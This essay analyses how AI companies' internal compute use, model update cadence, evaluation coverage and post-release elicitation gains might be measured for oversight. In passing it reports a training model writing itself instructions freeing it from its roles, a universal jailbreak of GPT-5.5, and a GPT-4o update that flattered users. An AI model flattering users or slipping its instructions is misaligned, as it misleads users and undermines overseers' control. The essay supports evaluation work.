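| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Training, research and internal use as a share of the total, at least | 52% | 66% |

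The rise from 52% to 66% may reflect a large move of computing power into the company, but these accounts put Claude's work for Anthropic's own staff in the same category as training and experiments. Internal inference would be 0.7% of all computing if running Claude for staff cost $60 million in those six months, and 34% if it cost $3 billion. The published total of $5.93 billion would be the same in either case. Anthropic could also have moved a billion dollars from experiments to agents during the period without changing that total.

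Anthropic describes its computing as a single resource shared across all workloads and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost among them, so a change in its allocation method could also change the percentages. Spending on serving customers is also an imperfect measure of their demand. Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it has, and Tom's Hardware takes this to mean that the shortage held serving costs down. Some of the fall in the customers' share may therefore reflect how Anthropic rationed its chips.

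The prospectus allows only a crude version of the capital share. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on computing and infrastructure in 2025, or 58%. This measure is much broader than the GovAI metric because the computing figure includes the cost of serving customers and the total includes marketing.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company with that plan can be expected to devote a growing share of its computing power to its own agents. Its investors have as much reason as regulators to want that missing figure disclosed. Outsiders can estimate a company's total computing power from the power capacity of its data centres, as Epoch AI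 has done for OpenAI, but that capacity doesn't show what the chips are used for.

### A hundredfold rise from an unknown base

When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold over the previous six months. Transformer's account omits the word "research", which turns this into a claim about all of OpenAI's computing. OpenAI did not publish the share at the start or end of the period, so readers can't tell whether internal coding inference now uses a large or small part of its research compute.

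| Share at the start | Share after a hundredfold rise | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.099 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 9.9 |

In the first case, coding agents use a negligible part of the research budget. In the second, they use a tenth of it, and the company has reorganised its research around them. The growth figure alone is consistent with both. It shows only that the starting share was 1% or less, since the final share can't exceed 100%. Growth this fast also can't last. A hundredfold rise in six months means doubling about every 27 days, and at that rate a share of 10% would reach 100% in three more months.

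In the same six months, the number of tokens that OpenAI's internal agents used grew about 22-fold. If both figures described the same work and research compute had stayed constant, each token would have needed about 4.5 times as much computing by the end. Larger models might account for some of that increase, but more likely the two figures describe different work. The other figure covers coding, while this one covers agents in general, which OpenAI's sales, marketing and finance teams were also starting to use.

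OpenAI's September post allows a rough estimate of how much inference its researchers use on average. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. The average must therefore be at least $940, which is what it would be if the lower half of researchers used nothing, the next 40% used $600 each and the top tenth used $7,000 each. The true average is probably well above that. A log-normal distribution, which often fits quantities where a few people account for most of the total, would put it at about $3,800.

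If OpenAI's research organisation had 2,000 people, an invented number, their agents would use between $1.9 million and $7.5 million of inference a day. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI, or $137 million a day. The researchers' agents would therefore account for between 1.4% and 5.5% of that spending. This range is too high because it is based on the prices developers pay, which exceed OpenAI's cost of running a model. If OpenAI kept 85 cents of every dollar after serving costs, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, the range would fall to between 0.2% and 0.8%.

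The share was lower still when OpenAI announced the hundredfold rise. OpenAI's chart, as Willison (2026) describes it, shows the median researcher spending about $150 to $165 a day in early July, roughly a quarter of the August level. Coding agents therefore probably took around 1% of OpenAI's computing or less when the rise was announced, and around 0.01% or less half a year before. This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, since it uses a guessed headcount and a profit margin taken from elsewhere, and leaves out everyone outside research. Still, it suggests that the true rise was closer to the smaller case in the table than to the larger one.

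A small share of computing power can support a lot of work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been below the humans'. Running time is not the same as output, and people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. But if the estimate above is roughly right, agents were running for three times as many hours as the staff worked while using at most a few percent of the company's computing power. An internal share of 20% or 30% is therefore too late a сue to start worrying about internal deployment.

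Anthropic has not published how it splits its computing, but it has published other internal figures. Its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development reports 30,000 concurrent agents and an R&D Automation Index, on which Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Both figures suggest heavy internal use, but converting either into a share of computing would require knowing how much computing each agent uses and the company's total. The number of agents is not enough, because an agent that waits an hour for an experiment to finish may use almost none. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this requires direct evidence from inside companies. The same argument applies to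 Anthropic's split of computing.

### Other reasons for the share to move

Observers would have trouble interpreting a company's internal share even if the company published it every month. The table below again uses the invented company with 100 units of computing power. Training runs and experiments take 60 units throughout.

| What changes | Internal inference | Service to customers | Internal share of all computing | Internal share of all inference | Unreleased models' share of internal inference |
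|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 36 | 4% | 10% | 25% |
| Internal use doubles | 8 | 36 | 7.7% | 18% | 25% |
| Serving customers takes half as much computing | 4 | 18 | 4.9% | 18% | 25% |
| Customers' demand doubles | 4 | 72 | 2.9% | 5.3% | 25% |
| Staff move to unreleased models | 4 | 36 | 4% | 10% | 75% |

Doubling internal use raises the internal share of all inference by exactly as much as halving the cost of serving customers, but only the first involves more activity inside the company. Costs do fall this quickly. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* reports that Terra, the middle model in the GPT-5.6 family, matches GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price. Cheaper inference can also hide growth in internal use. If agents do twice as much work and each task takes half the computing, the computing used for internal inference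 stays the same.

Each additional customer lowers the internal share without making internal work any safer, and OpenAI's models have reached 1 billion active users and more than 2 million businesses. Reading the share together with the absolute amount of internal computing corrects for this. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is roughly three times that of 2025, so if its internal share had stayed constant, it would still have been running roughly three times as much inference for its own staff.

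The last row of the table is the most important for the release gate and the hardest to observe. Employees often use the same models as customers. A rise in internal inference on a public model adds less of the risk that a release gate misses than a rise on an unreleased one, because the public model has already passed its release tests. Some risk remains, because staff may run it with fewer safeguards and more access. The unreleased share is meant to separate internal use of public and unreleased models, but it drops on the day of a launch, such as GPT-5.6's on 9 July, even if employees' work stays the same.

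Some evidence suggests that unreleased models increase internal use. While OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 internally, average daily output from the model per active researcher was more than twice the highest level recorded for GPT-5.5. Willison guesses that a similar effect explains the steep rise in spending from late July, when he thinks employees may have got access to the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. The timing is also consistent with a switch to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just become generally available. On 7 August, in the middle of the rise, OpenAI restricted Astra to research environments with higher security, but the median researcher was still spending around $600 a day at the end of the month.

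The same restriction produced the only public data on how a company shifts computing between an unreleased model and its other models. In the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about 25% of that computing before the restriction and about 11% a week later. The total hardly changed. This computing was used for training, so it would not count towards internal inference, but the data show that OpenAI can track its computing by class of model from week to week. They also show how quickly researchers can reassign chips freed by a safety rule.

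## How often models are updated, before and after release

Records of computing power show how much staff use a model, but the model behind a given name can change from one month to the next. A safety test covers only one version, so if the company replaces that version after release, customers may be using one that no outsider has tested. Before release, staff may start using a new checkpoint before anyone has finished assessing the previous one. The frequency of updates shows how often either could happen, but not how much each update matters.

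### Four kinds of change

| Change | Example | How outsiders find out |
|---|---|---|
| A new named model | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | The company announces it |
| A new version under the same name | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Sometimes from an announcement, otherwise by testing |
| New instructions or safeguards around the model | Biology safeguards of Claude Fable 5 | Sometimes from an announcement, otherwise by testing |
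| A new internal checkpoint | Versions of GPT-6 Astra in training | Only from the company or someone it gives access to |

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether the model has changed. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that these are the same model with different safeguards, so counting names would count one model twice. A developer can also use one name in its API (the interface through which other software uses a model) for a series of updated versions. Version numbers don't reliably show the size of a change either. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted by Willison, says they reflect the order of release and a model's relationship to others as well as how much the model improved.

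Even announced changes are easy to miss. Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists the launch of Fable 5.2 on 9 November, but the company's product log, *Release notes*, has no entry for that day. According to the log, customers can now choose a version of the desktop app that updates about once a day. Most of these updates probably don't change the model, but they can change what it can access on a customer's computer. Capability gains that occur without a change to the model need a separate measure.

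Outsiders can't send queries to an internal checkpoint, so they can't detect a new one. Willison describes a case that OpenAI chose to report, in which a model in training had to summarise its own work to save space. It added invented instructions to the summary, telling itself it was free from the roles that bind other chatbots. OpenAI saw no effect on the model's later behaviour and said the final Astra came from a different training run. Tests of the released Astra would probably not have revealed the incident.

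### Intervals between launches

Anthropic launched eight models between June and November 2026, counting each Fable and Mythos pair as one. Two of these launches are easy to overlook because they were of cheaper models. Their dates come from *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) and CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO*.

| Launch in 2026 | Model | Days since the last launch | Days since the last model in the same tier |
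|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Start of series | Start of series |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | 21 | Start of series |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | 24 | Start of series |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | 39 | 84 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | 21 | 60 |
| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 90 |
| 7 October | Haiku 5.5 | 9 | About a year |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | 33 | 69 |

The seven intervals between the company's model releases are 21, 24, 39, 21, 6, 9 and 33 days, with a median of 21 days and no clear trend. Leaving out Sonnet 5 merges the first two intervals into one of 45 days. The intervals up to the end of September then become 45, 39, 21 and 6 days, which makes releases appear to speed up steadily.

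By 30 November, another 21 days had passed without a launch. That interval may grow much longer, because Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

A customer who always used the latest model in one Anthropic tier (Fable, Opus or Sonnet) got a new one every 60 to 90 days. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 came out six days apart, but they belong to different tiers, so that gap is a poor guide to how quickly a customer's model changes. OpenAI replaced its Sol models faster, twice in 56 days. It released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, had GPT-6.1 Sol on sale by 26 October and released GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Google released three Gemini 4 models within nine days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), but they were different products, not successive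 versions of one.

Epoch AI has measured how often the most capable public model changes across all companies. GPT-4 led Epoch's capabilities index for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, The Decoder reports. If an outside evaluation took seven weeks from release, about half of these leading models would therefore lose the lead before it was finished. The figure doesn't include cheaper models, changes to safeguards or internal checkpoints, so it understates how often models change.

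### Coverage

A simple way to combine the speed of updates with the speed of testing is coverage, the share of days on which the version in use had a completed outside evaluation:

**coverage = days with a completed evaluation of the current version ÷ all days**

If a version stays in use for T days and its evaluation finishes E days after release, coverage is (T − E) ÷ T, or zero if E is at least T. A 30-day evaluation gives 33% coverage if the company replaces its model every 45 days, and zero if it does so every 21 days.

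The table applies the same assumed 30 days to Anthropic's launches.

| Model in use | Days in use before replacement | Days covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whichever model Anthropic launched last | 21, 24, 39, 21, 6, 9, 33 | 12 of 153 | 8% |
| The latest Fable | 84, 69 | 93 of 153 | 61% |
| The latest Opus | 60 | 30 of 60 | 50% |
| The latest Sonnet | 90 | 60 of 90 | 67% |

The figures by tier are more useful because customers don't stop using Fable when a new Haiku comes out. These figures are still upper limits for an evaluation of that length, because any unannounced update under the same name would lower them.

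Testing before release can, in principle, raise coverage to 100%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR and Frontier Design among the outside evaluators that tested the model before launch. If the evaluators finished by launch and Anthropic released the exact version they tested, an evaluation covered Opus 5.5 from its first day.

A company may have a good reason to release a different version from the one outsiders tested. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning a method that gets past the safeguards on any request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. That presumably made customers safer, but their safeguards were no longer the ones the institute had broken. If only the safeguards had changed, the institute's results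 on the model's hacking skill would still apply. It therefore makes sense to calculate coverage separately for capability and safeguards, and to specify how thorough an evaluation must be to count, since a company could otherwise get full coverage from a two-day test.

For internal use, time is measured from when staff first use a checkpoint for real work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. If an evaluation took 30 days, the model would be used for research for 16 days before the evaluation finished. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would be long enough to complete the evaluation, and says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

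Even a wait may achieve little if checkpoints arrive quickly. Suppose a company produces a better checkpoint every 10 days, and each must wait 14 days before researchers can use it. They would use each one from its 14th day to its 24th, then move to the next. A 30-day evaluation would always finish after researchers had moved on, so coverage would be zero. The wait could instead apply only to the first checkpoint of a new model, but then later checkpoints could enter use immediately.

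When models are updated faster, a finished evaluation covers less of each version's life. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. If that halved the life of each version from 60 days to 30, coverage with a 30-day evaluation would fall from 50% to zero. Companies rarely publish how often their staff receive new checkpoints, so outsiders can't calculate internal coverage for any of them.

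### Evidence that updates change behaviour

The best-known early study is *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that every number in the test was prime. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", so neither was checking. A later draft added non-prime numbers, and the accuracy fell from 84% to 51%.

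Narayanan and Kapoor also criticised the coding test. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test counted such code as a failure even if it was correct. They concluded that the study had found a change in behaviour, which many readers had mistaken for a loss of ability. This seems right, but a change in behaviour can still matter. It can break a customer's software or affect whether a model refuses a dangerous request.

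Chen, Zaharia and Zou also measured how often a version gave a different answer when asked the same question again. The rates were 2.8% and 7.0%, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). At the higher rate, about 35 answers in a 500-question test would change without any update. According to the same paper, none of the earlier studies it reviews states the smallest change its method can detect. One of those studies, by Kirgis and colleagues, tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Two tests can't show when the change happened, or whether it came from one large update or several small ones. *ChatLog* (2023) tried to solve this problem by asking ChatGPT questions from 21 benchmarks at daily and monthly intervals.

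OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a clearer example of an update that did harm. The company released it on 25 April under the existing name and began to withdraw it on 28 April, because the model had become excessively flattering and was endorsing users' bad ideas and doubts. OpenAI said that its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific launch test for flattery. Any evaluation of the original 2024 GPT-4o would have been out of date, and a new 30-day evaluation could not have finished before the withdrawal began.

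In 2026, the AI Security Institute tested the capabilities of two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. The first completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 runs, and the later one did so in 6 of 10. A report that named only the model and not the checkpoint could accurately give either result.

The success rate doubled, but 10 runs each are too few to show that the later checkpoint was better. If the two were equally capable, the later one would still get at least six of the nine total successes about 18% of the time. The institute would have needed about 42 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60% by the usual statistical standard. The comparison also assumes that both checkpoints had the same tools and computing budget. An improvement is still the more likely explanation, since developers train later checkpoints to be better, but its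 size is very uncertain.

### Detecting unannounced changes

Asking a model the same questions repeatedly can reveal changes that the company didn't announce. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes one of the cheapest methods. Every hour, a program sends a short prompt and requests only one token in reply and the probabilities the model gave to its options. These probabilities shift slightly when the model changes, even if the reply stays the same. The method raises an alarm when the shift is at least 12 standard deviations above its running average and exceeds a fixed minimum.

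The researchers followed 189 endpoints (access points to a particular model) from 10 providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might have expected to stay the same because anyone can download the weights. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly.

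Without confirmation from providers, it is hard to say how many of the 37 alarms were false. Hourly checks of 189 endpoints over four months come to roughly 550,000 checks, so even if every alarm were false, the false-alarm rate would be only about one in 15,000. That rate doesn't account for missed changes, which the record doesn't show, and a strict threshold probably misses some.

The method works only if the provider reveals probabilities, and not all do. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes an alternative called B3IT, which uses only the text that a model returns. It searches for prompts where the model is almost equally likely to output either of two tokens. When the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is low, a very small change in the model can shift nearly all its answers to one of those tokens.

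A short calculation shows why this works. If a model's internal scores for two tokens differ by Δ and the temperature is T, the odds between them are:

**odds = e^(Δ/T)**

When two tokens tie (Δ = 0), each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If an update shifts the difference to 0.05, the favoured token's share at a temperature of 1 rises only to 51%, which would take thousands of queries to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to over 99%, and a handful of queries is enough. On a benchmark of small, deliberate changes, B3IT performed about as well as methods that use token probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best method that uses only text. The benchmark doesn't give a false-alarm rate for commercial models, because measuring one would require providers to confirm or deny each change.

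A reseller could also give customers a cheaper model than the one they paid for. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test for this. All these methods can detect a change but not whether it matters. Compressing a model to save money could produce the same test result as training it to be better at hacking. The methods are best used to decide when to repeat a slower safety test.

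### Small updates and safety fixes

Many updates are minor or make a model safer, so frequent updates may be a good sign. Anthropic found less undesirable behaviour in Sonnet 5 than in its predecessor, and its best results to date in Opus 5.5. A company could achieve high coverage by delaying repairs to known weaknesses, which a safety measure should not encourage.

The simplest response is to count only the most important launches. Without the two Sonnets and the Haiku, Anthropic's intervals become 45, 39, 21 and 48 days, and coverage of its latest launch rises from 8% to 27%. But smaller models can also cause harm. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from Haiku 4.5, and Haiku 5.5 is the first Haiku with built-in safeguards against some high-risk hacking requests.

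It would be better to weight an update by its measured effects and by how many people and agents use the model. Any increase in dangerous capability, weakening of safeguards or new access to tools should count, and an improvement in one area shouldn't cancel a decline in another. Sonnet 5, for example, behaved better than its predecessor but was also more capable of working on its own. Fewer refusals could mean that the safeguards became more accurate or merely looser. TecAdmin reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1, but a tester would have to try harmful requests on both versions to find out which explanation is right.

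The company's intentions can't determine how much testing an update gets, because OpenAI wrongly expected the GPT-4o update to be an improvement. Every update therefore needs at least a short standard test, and a full evaluation if the result changes by more than the model's normal variation. Urgent safety fixes could go out immediately without redoing the model's earlier capability tests, but the new safeguards would count as untested until an outsider had checked them.

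Each update should always be compared with the last fully evaluated version, including when applying any legal trigger for a new assessment. For example, a rule might require a full evaluation when a model's success rate on a hacking test rises by 10 percentage points. If each update were compared only with the one before it, ten updates that each added 3 points would raise the rate by 30 points without triggering an evaluation. The fourth update would trigger one if the comparison were with the last fully evaluated version.

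## Capability gains found after release

A model that nobody updates can still become more capable in practice, because people learn how to get more out of it. Researchers call this elicitation. If testers did it poorly before launch, customers may later find abilities that the tests missed. The elicitation gain measures how much the tests missed:

**elicitation gain = best score later obtained from a model − its score in pre-release tests**

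Both scores must come from the same version of the model on the same tasks, marked the same way. A model that scored 40% on a set of hacking tasks before release and 55% a year later with better tools has a gain of 15 points. If the company updated the model under the same name in the meantime, some of those points may come from the update. A tester can check by first repeating the original test exactly. If the repeat gives 46%, six points come from an update or chance, and nine from better elicitation. A copy that a customer has lightly fine-tuned (trained a little further) still counts as the same model, since the customer started from what the company released.

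Chance can inflate the measured gain because the formula takes the best later score. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, the best of ten identical runs will average about 61%. An observer would record a gain of about 11 points even though nobody had found a better method. Choosing the best method on one set of tasks and then scoring it on another avoids this inflation.

### Compute-equivalent gain

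*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five kinds of techniques: better prompts, new tools, harnesses, choosing among several attempted solutions, and fine-tuning on better data. Several of these work partly by using more computation per task.

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten on a test of general knowledge may represent very different improvements. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert each improvement into the extra training that would have achieved the same result:

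**compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C**

C is the computing power used to train the model. C′ is the computing power needed to train a model that reaches the improved score without the technique. A gain of 5 means the technique raised the score as much as training with five times the computing power would have.

In one example, a model wrote 100 solutions to each school-level mathematics problem, and a fine-tuned copy of it picked the one most likely to be right. With this method, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) beat one with 175 billion that answered directly. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computing power to train, so the method improved performance more than that increase in training compute did.

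Often no larger model has a suitable score for comparison, so the gain has to be estimated from a trend. For example, one technique raised a mathematics score by 8 points, and a model with 200 times more training scored 20 points higher on the same test. If each equal multiple of training adds the same number of points, the technique's gain is equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8, times more training.

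| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost, as a multiple of normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| A calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
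| A harness that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | 80 |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | 1 |

The cost of a technique matters as much as the gains it produces. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing power that trained GPT-4. At 0.1% of that, a technique would cost $50,000, so many more people can afford to improve such a model than to train one.

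The individual estimates are shaky, by the paper's own account. It includes no original experiments, and some of the larger models in its comparisons were undertrained for their size, which inflates the gains. The trend method gives a figure of 1.2 million for one combination of techniques, but a number this large may only mean that extra training hardly helps on that benchmark. The measure is meaningless for tasks that no model can do without tools, such as browsing the web.

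The figures also describe past gains and may not predict later ones, which depend on what improvements remain to be found. Before release, developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools, so a competent release test already includes much of what these techniques once added.

### What evaluators could add

METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or building a simple website. In METR's most basic harness, the pretrained model completed 5% of the tasks, while the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, completed 30%.

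METR then kept that version and improved the harness. It added tools for browsing and editing files, and had the model propose eight actions at each step and a second model pick the best one. The score rose 8 percentage points, to 38%. Only this rise counts as an elicitation gain, because the earlier one came from changes to the model. It was not statistically significant, although METR had put real effort into the harness.

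METR tentatively concluded that outsiders can't easily make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work, though METR still expected substantial room for improvement. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited service, and most of its test tasks were not dangerous. Developers have less commercial reason to train a model for dangerous tasks, so outsiders may be able to improve its performance on them more.

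A newer comparison, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), also found little gain from replacing METR's general-purpose harnesses with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI optimise for their own models. When METR resampled its results to allow for chance, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's simple harness 50.7% of the time. GPT-5 did better in Codex only 14.5% of the time. Giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

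*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical essay, claims that much of the recent improvement in real-world use came from these two products and that METR's chart misses it. METR's comparison is evidence against this for the two models it covers, but people normally use the products interactively, and METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a task by offering more help, though no user was there to reply. A customer who corrects the agent partway through may well get better results than METR did.

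### ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses

The choice of harness made a very large difference to results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model chooses which notes to carry forward from one move to the next. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

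| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Astra's best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ by 37.2 points. ARC Prize published both on the same day, so the difference shows how sensitive Astra's score is to elicitation, not a gain found after release. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, less than the $26,000 for the best standard run.

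Mixing the two harnesses badly distorts comparisons between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness.

Sol had already shown the same sensitivity. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published 20 days after Sol's launch, examined why the model played so badly. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it needed a sixth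 as many output tokens.

These results are compatible with METR's. Adding features to a harness that already works seems to achieve little, but a harness that omits something the model learned to rely on can hide most of its ability. OpenAI says a generic harness had earlier produced a surprisingly low score on another public benchmark by dropping a model's reasoning. Outside evaluators who want to treat every company's models alike are especially likely to make this mistake.

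### More money per task

Even with a suitable harness, a model may run out of budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and must write a proof that the Lean software can verify. Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none.

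Epoch also let Astra make further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts it solved five problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the last three problems cost more than $300, so the official test could not have recorded any of them. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem, while all the attempts without the limit brought the total to over $220,000, or $44,000 per solved problem. Epoch used a pre-release version of Astra throughout, so the rise from two to five solved problems is another case of sensitivity, here mostly to spending.

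By 29 October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of proofs by an unreleased model, so the total does not show that Astra improved from 2 to 17. In the benchmark's paper, also titled *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) object that such announcements usually omit the cost and the failed attempts, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between the two models comes from ability rather than spending.

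Token budgets also affect results in hacking tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated attack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only with budgets above 10 million tokens, and that some tasks needed 50 million.

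AISI nevertheless uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its published time horizons in hacking. A low limit reduces success most on the longest tasks, which need the most tokens, and those tasks determine a strong model's horizon. The limit may matter less for the newest models in that analysis, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because they solved nearly all of the longest tasks without exceeding it.

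### Few true before-and-after series

A proper series would test one unchanged model at launch and again after, say, three, six and twelve months, each time with the best methods then known. Very few public results come close. METR tested GPT-4 with versions of its own harness spanning about a year of improvements, but it ran all the versions together afterwards.

The Sol result is the clearest case of an unchanged public model scoring higher after launch, but it has weaknesses. OpenAI ran the test itself, the games are unrelated to dangerous abilities, and the lower score did not come from a pre-release safety test. ChatGPT and Codex also already used both settings, so customers had the more capable Sol from the first day, and only the public measurement improved 20 days later.

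Some gains are not measured by any score. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a claim by Ryan Fedasiuk that the public models Sol and Fable then reproduced one of the results in their ordinary chat interfaces. If so, customers already had access to the ability but had not thought to ask for it. This is an anecdote, but a fixed set of test tasks would never reveal this kind of gain.

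In hacking, the AISI figures compare results at different budgets, not at different dates. Biology is harder to track because the most realistic tests compare beginners who have a model's help with beginners who don't. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls such studies extremely resource-intensive and possibly not feasible for every model. The expense of repeating one on an old model would be hard to justify when the best public model changes about every seven weeks.

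Outsiders can test a public model without the developer's permission, since anyone can buy access to it. To measure its capability gain since release, they would also need the developer to publish the model's score at release, along with the tasks, harness and budget used to obtain it, but developers have good reasons to keep some dangerous tasks secret.

### The same mistake before internal use

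A large elicitation gain means that the release test understated what the model could do, and so probably the risk of releasing it. A company that tests a model before giving it to staff relies on the same kind of test, so it can also underestimate the danger before release.

For example, a company might allow internal use of any model that completes fewer than 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The company approves a model that scores 40% in a generic harness with a small budget. Its engineers then run the model in the company's best harness, where it could complete 70% of the tasks. The company is then using a model with a dangerous level of capability weeks or months before customers get it. If outsiders first reach 70% after release, the gain will seem to have arisen after release, even though the model was already that capable in internal use.

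Insiders are well placed to find such gains first. They know which settings the model was trained with, and they may have versions that refuse nothing. They also spend heavily on inference. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher's daily inference cost was more than twice what Epoch's benchmark allows for a whole problem. According to Frontier Model Forum, tests of whether a model removes an important obstacle to causing harm currently take a few days to a couple of weeks. Staff and their agents can keep experimenting for much longer.

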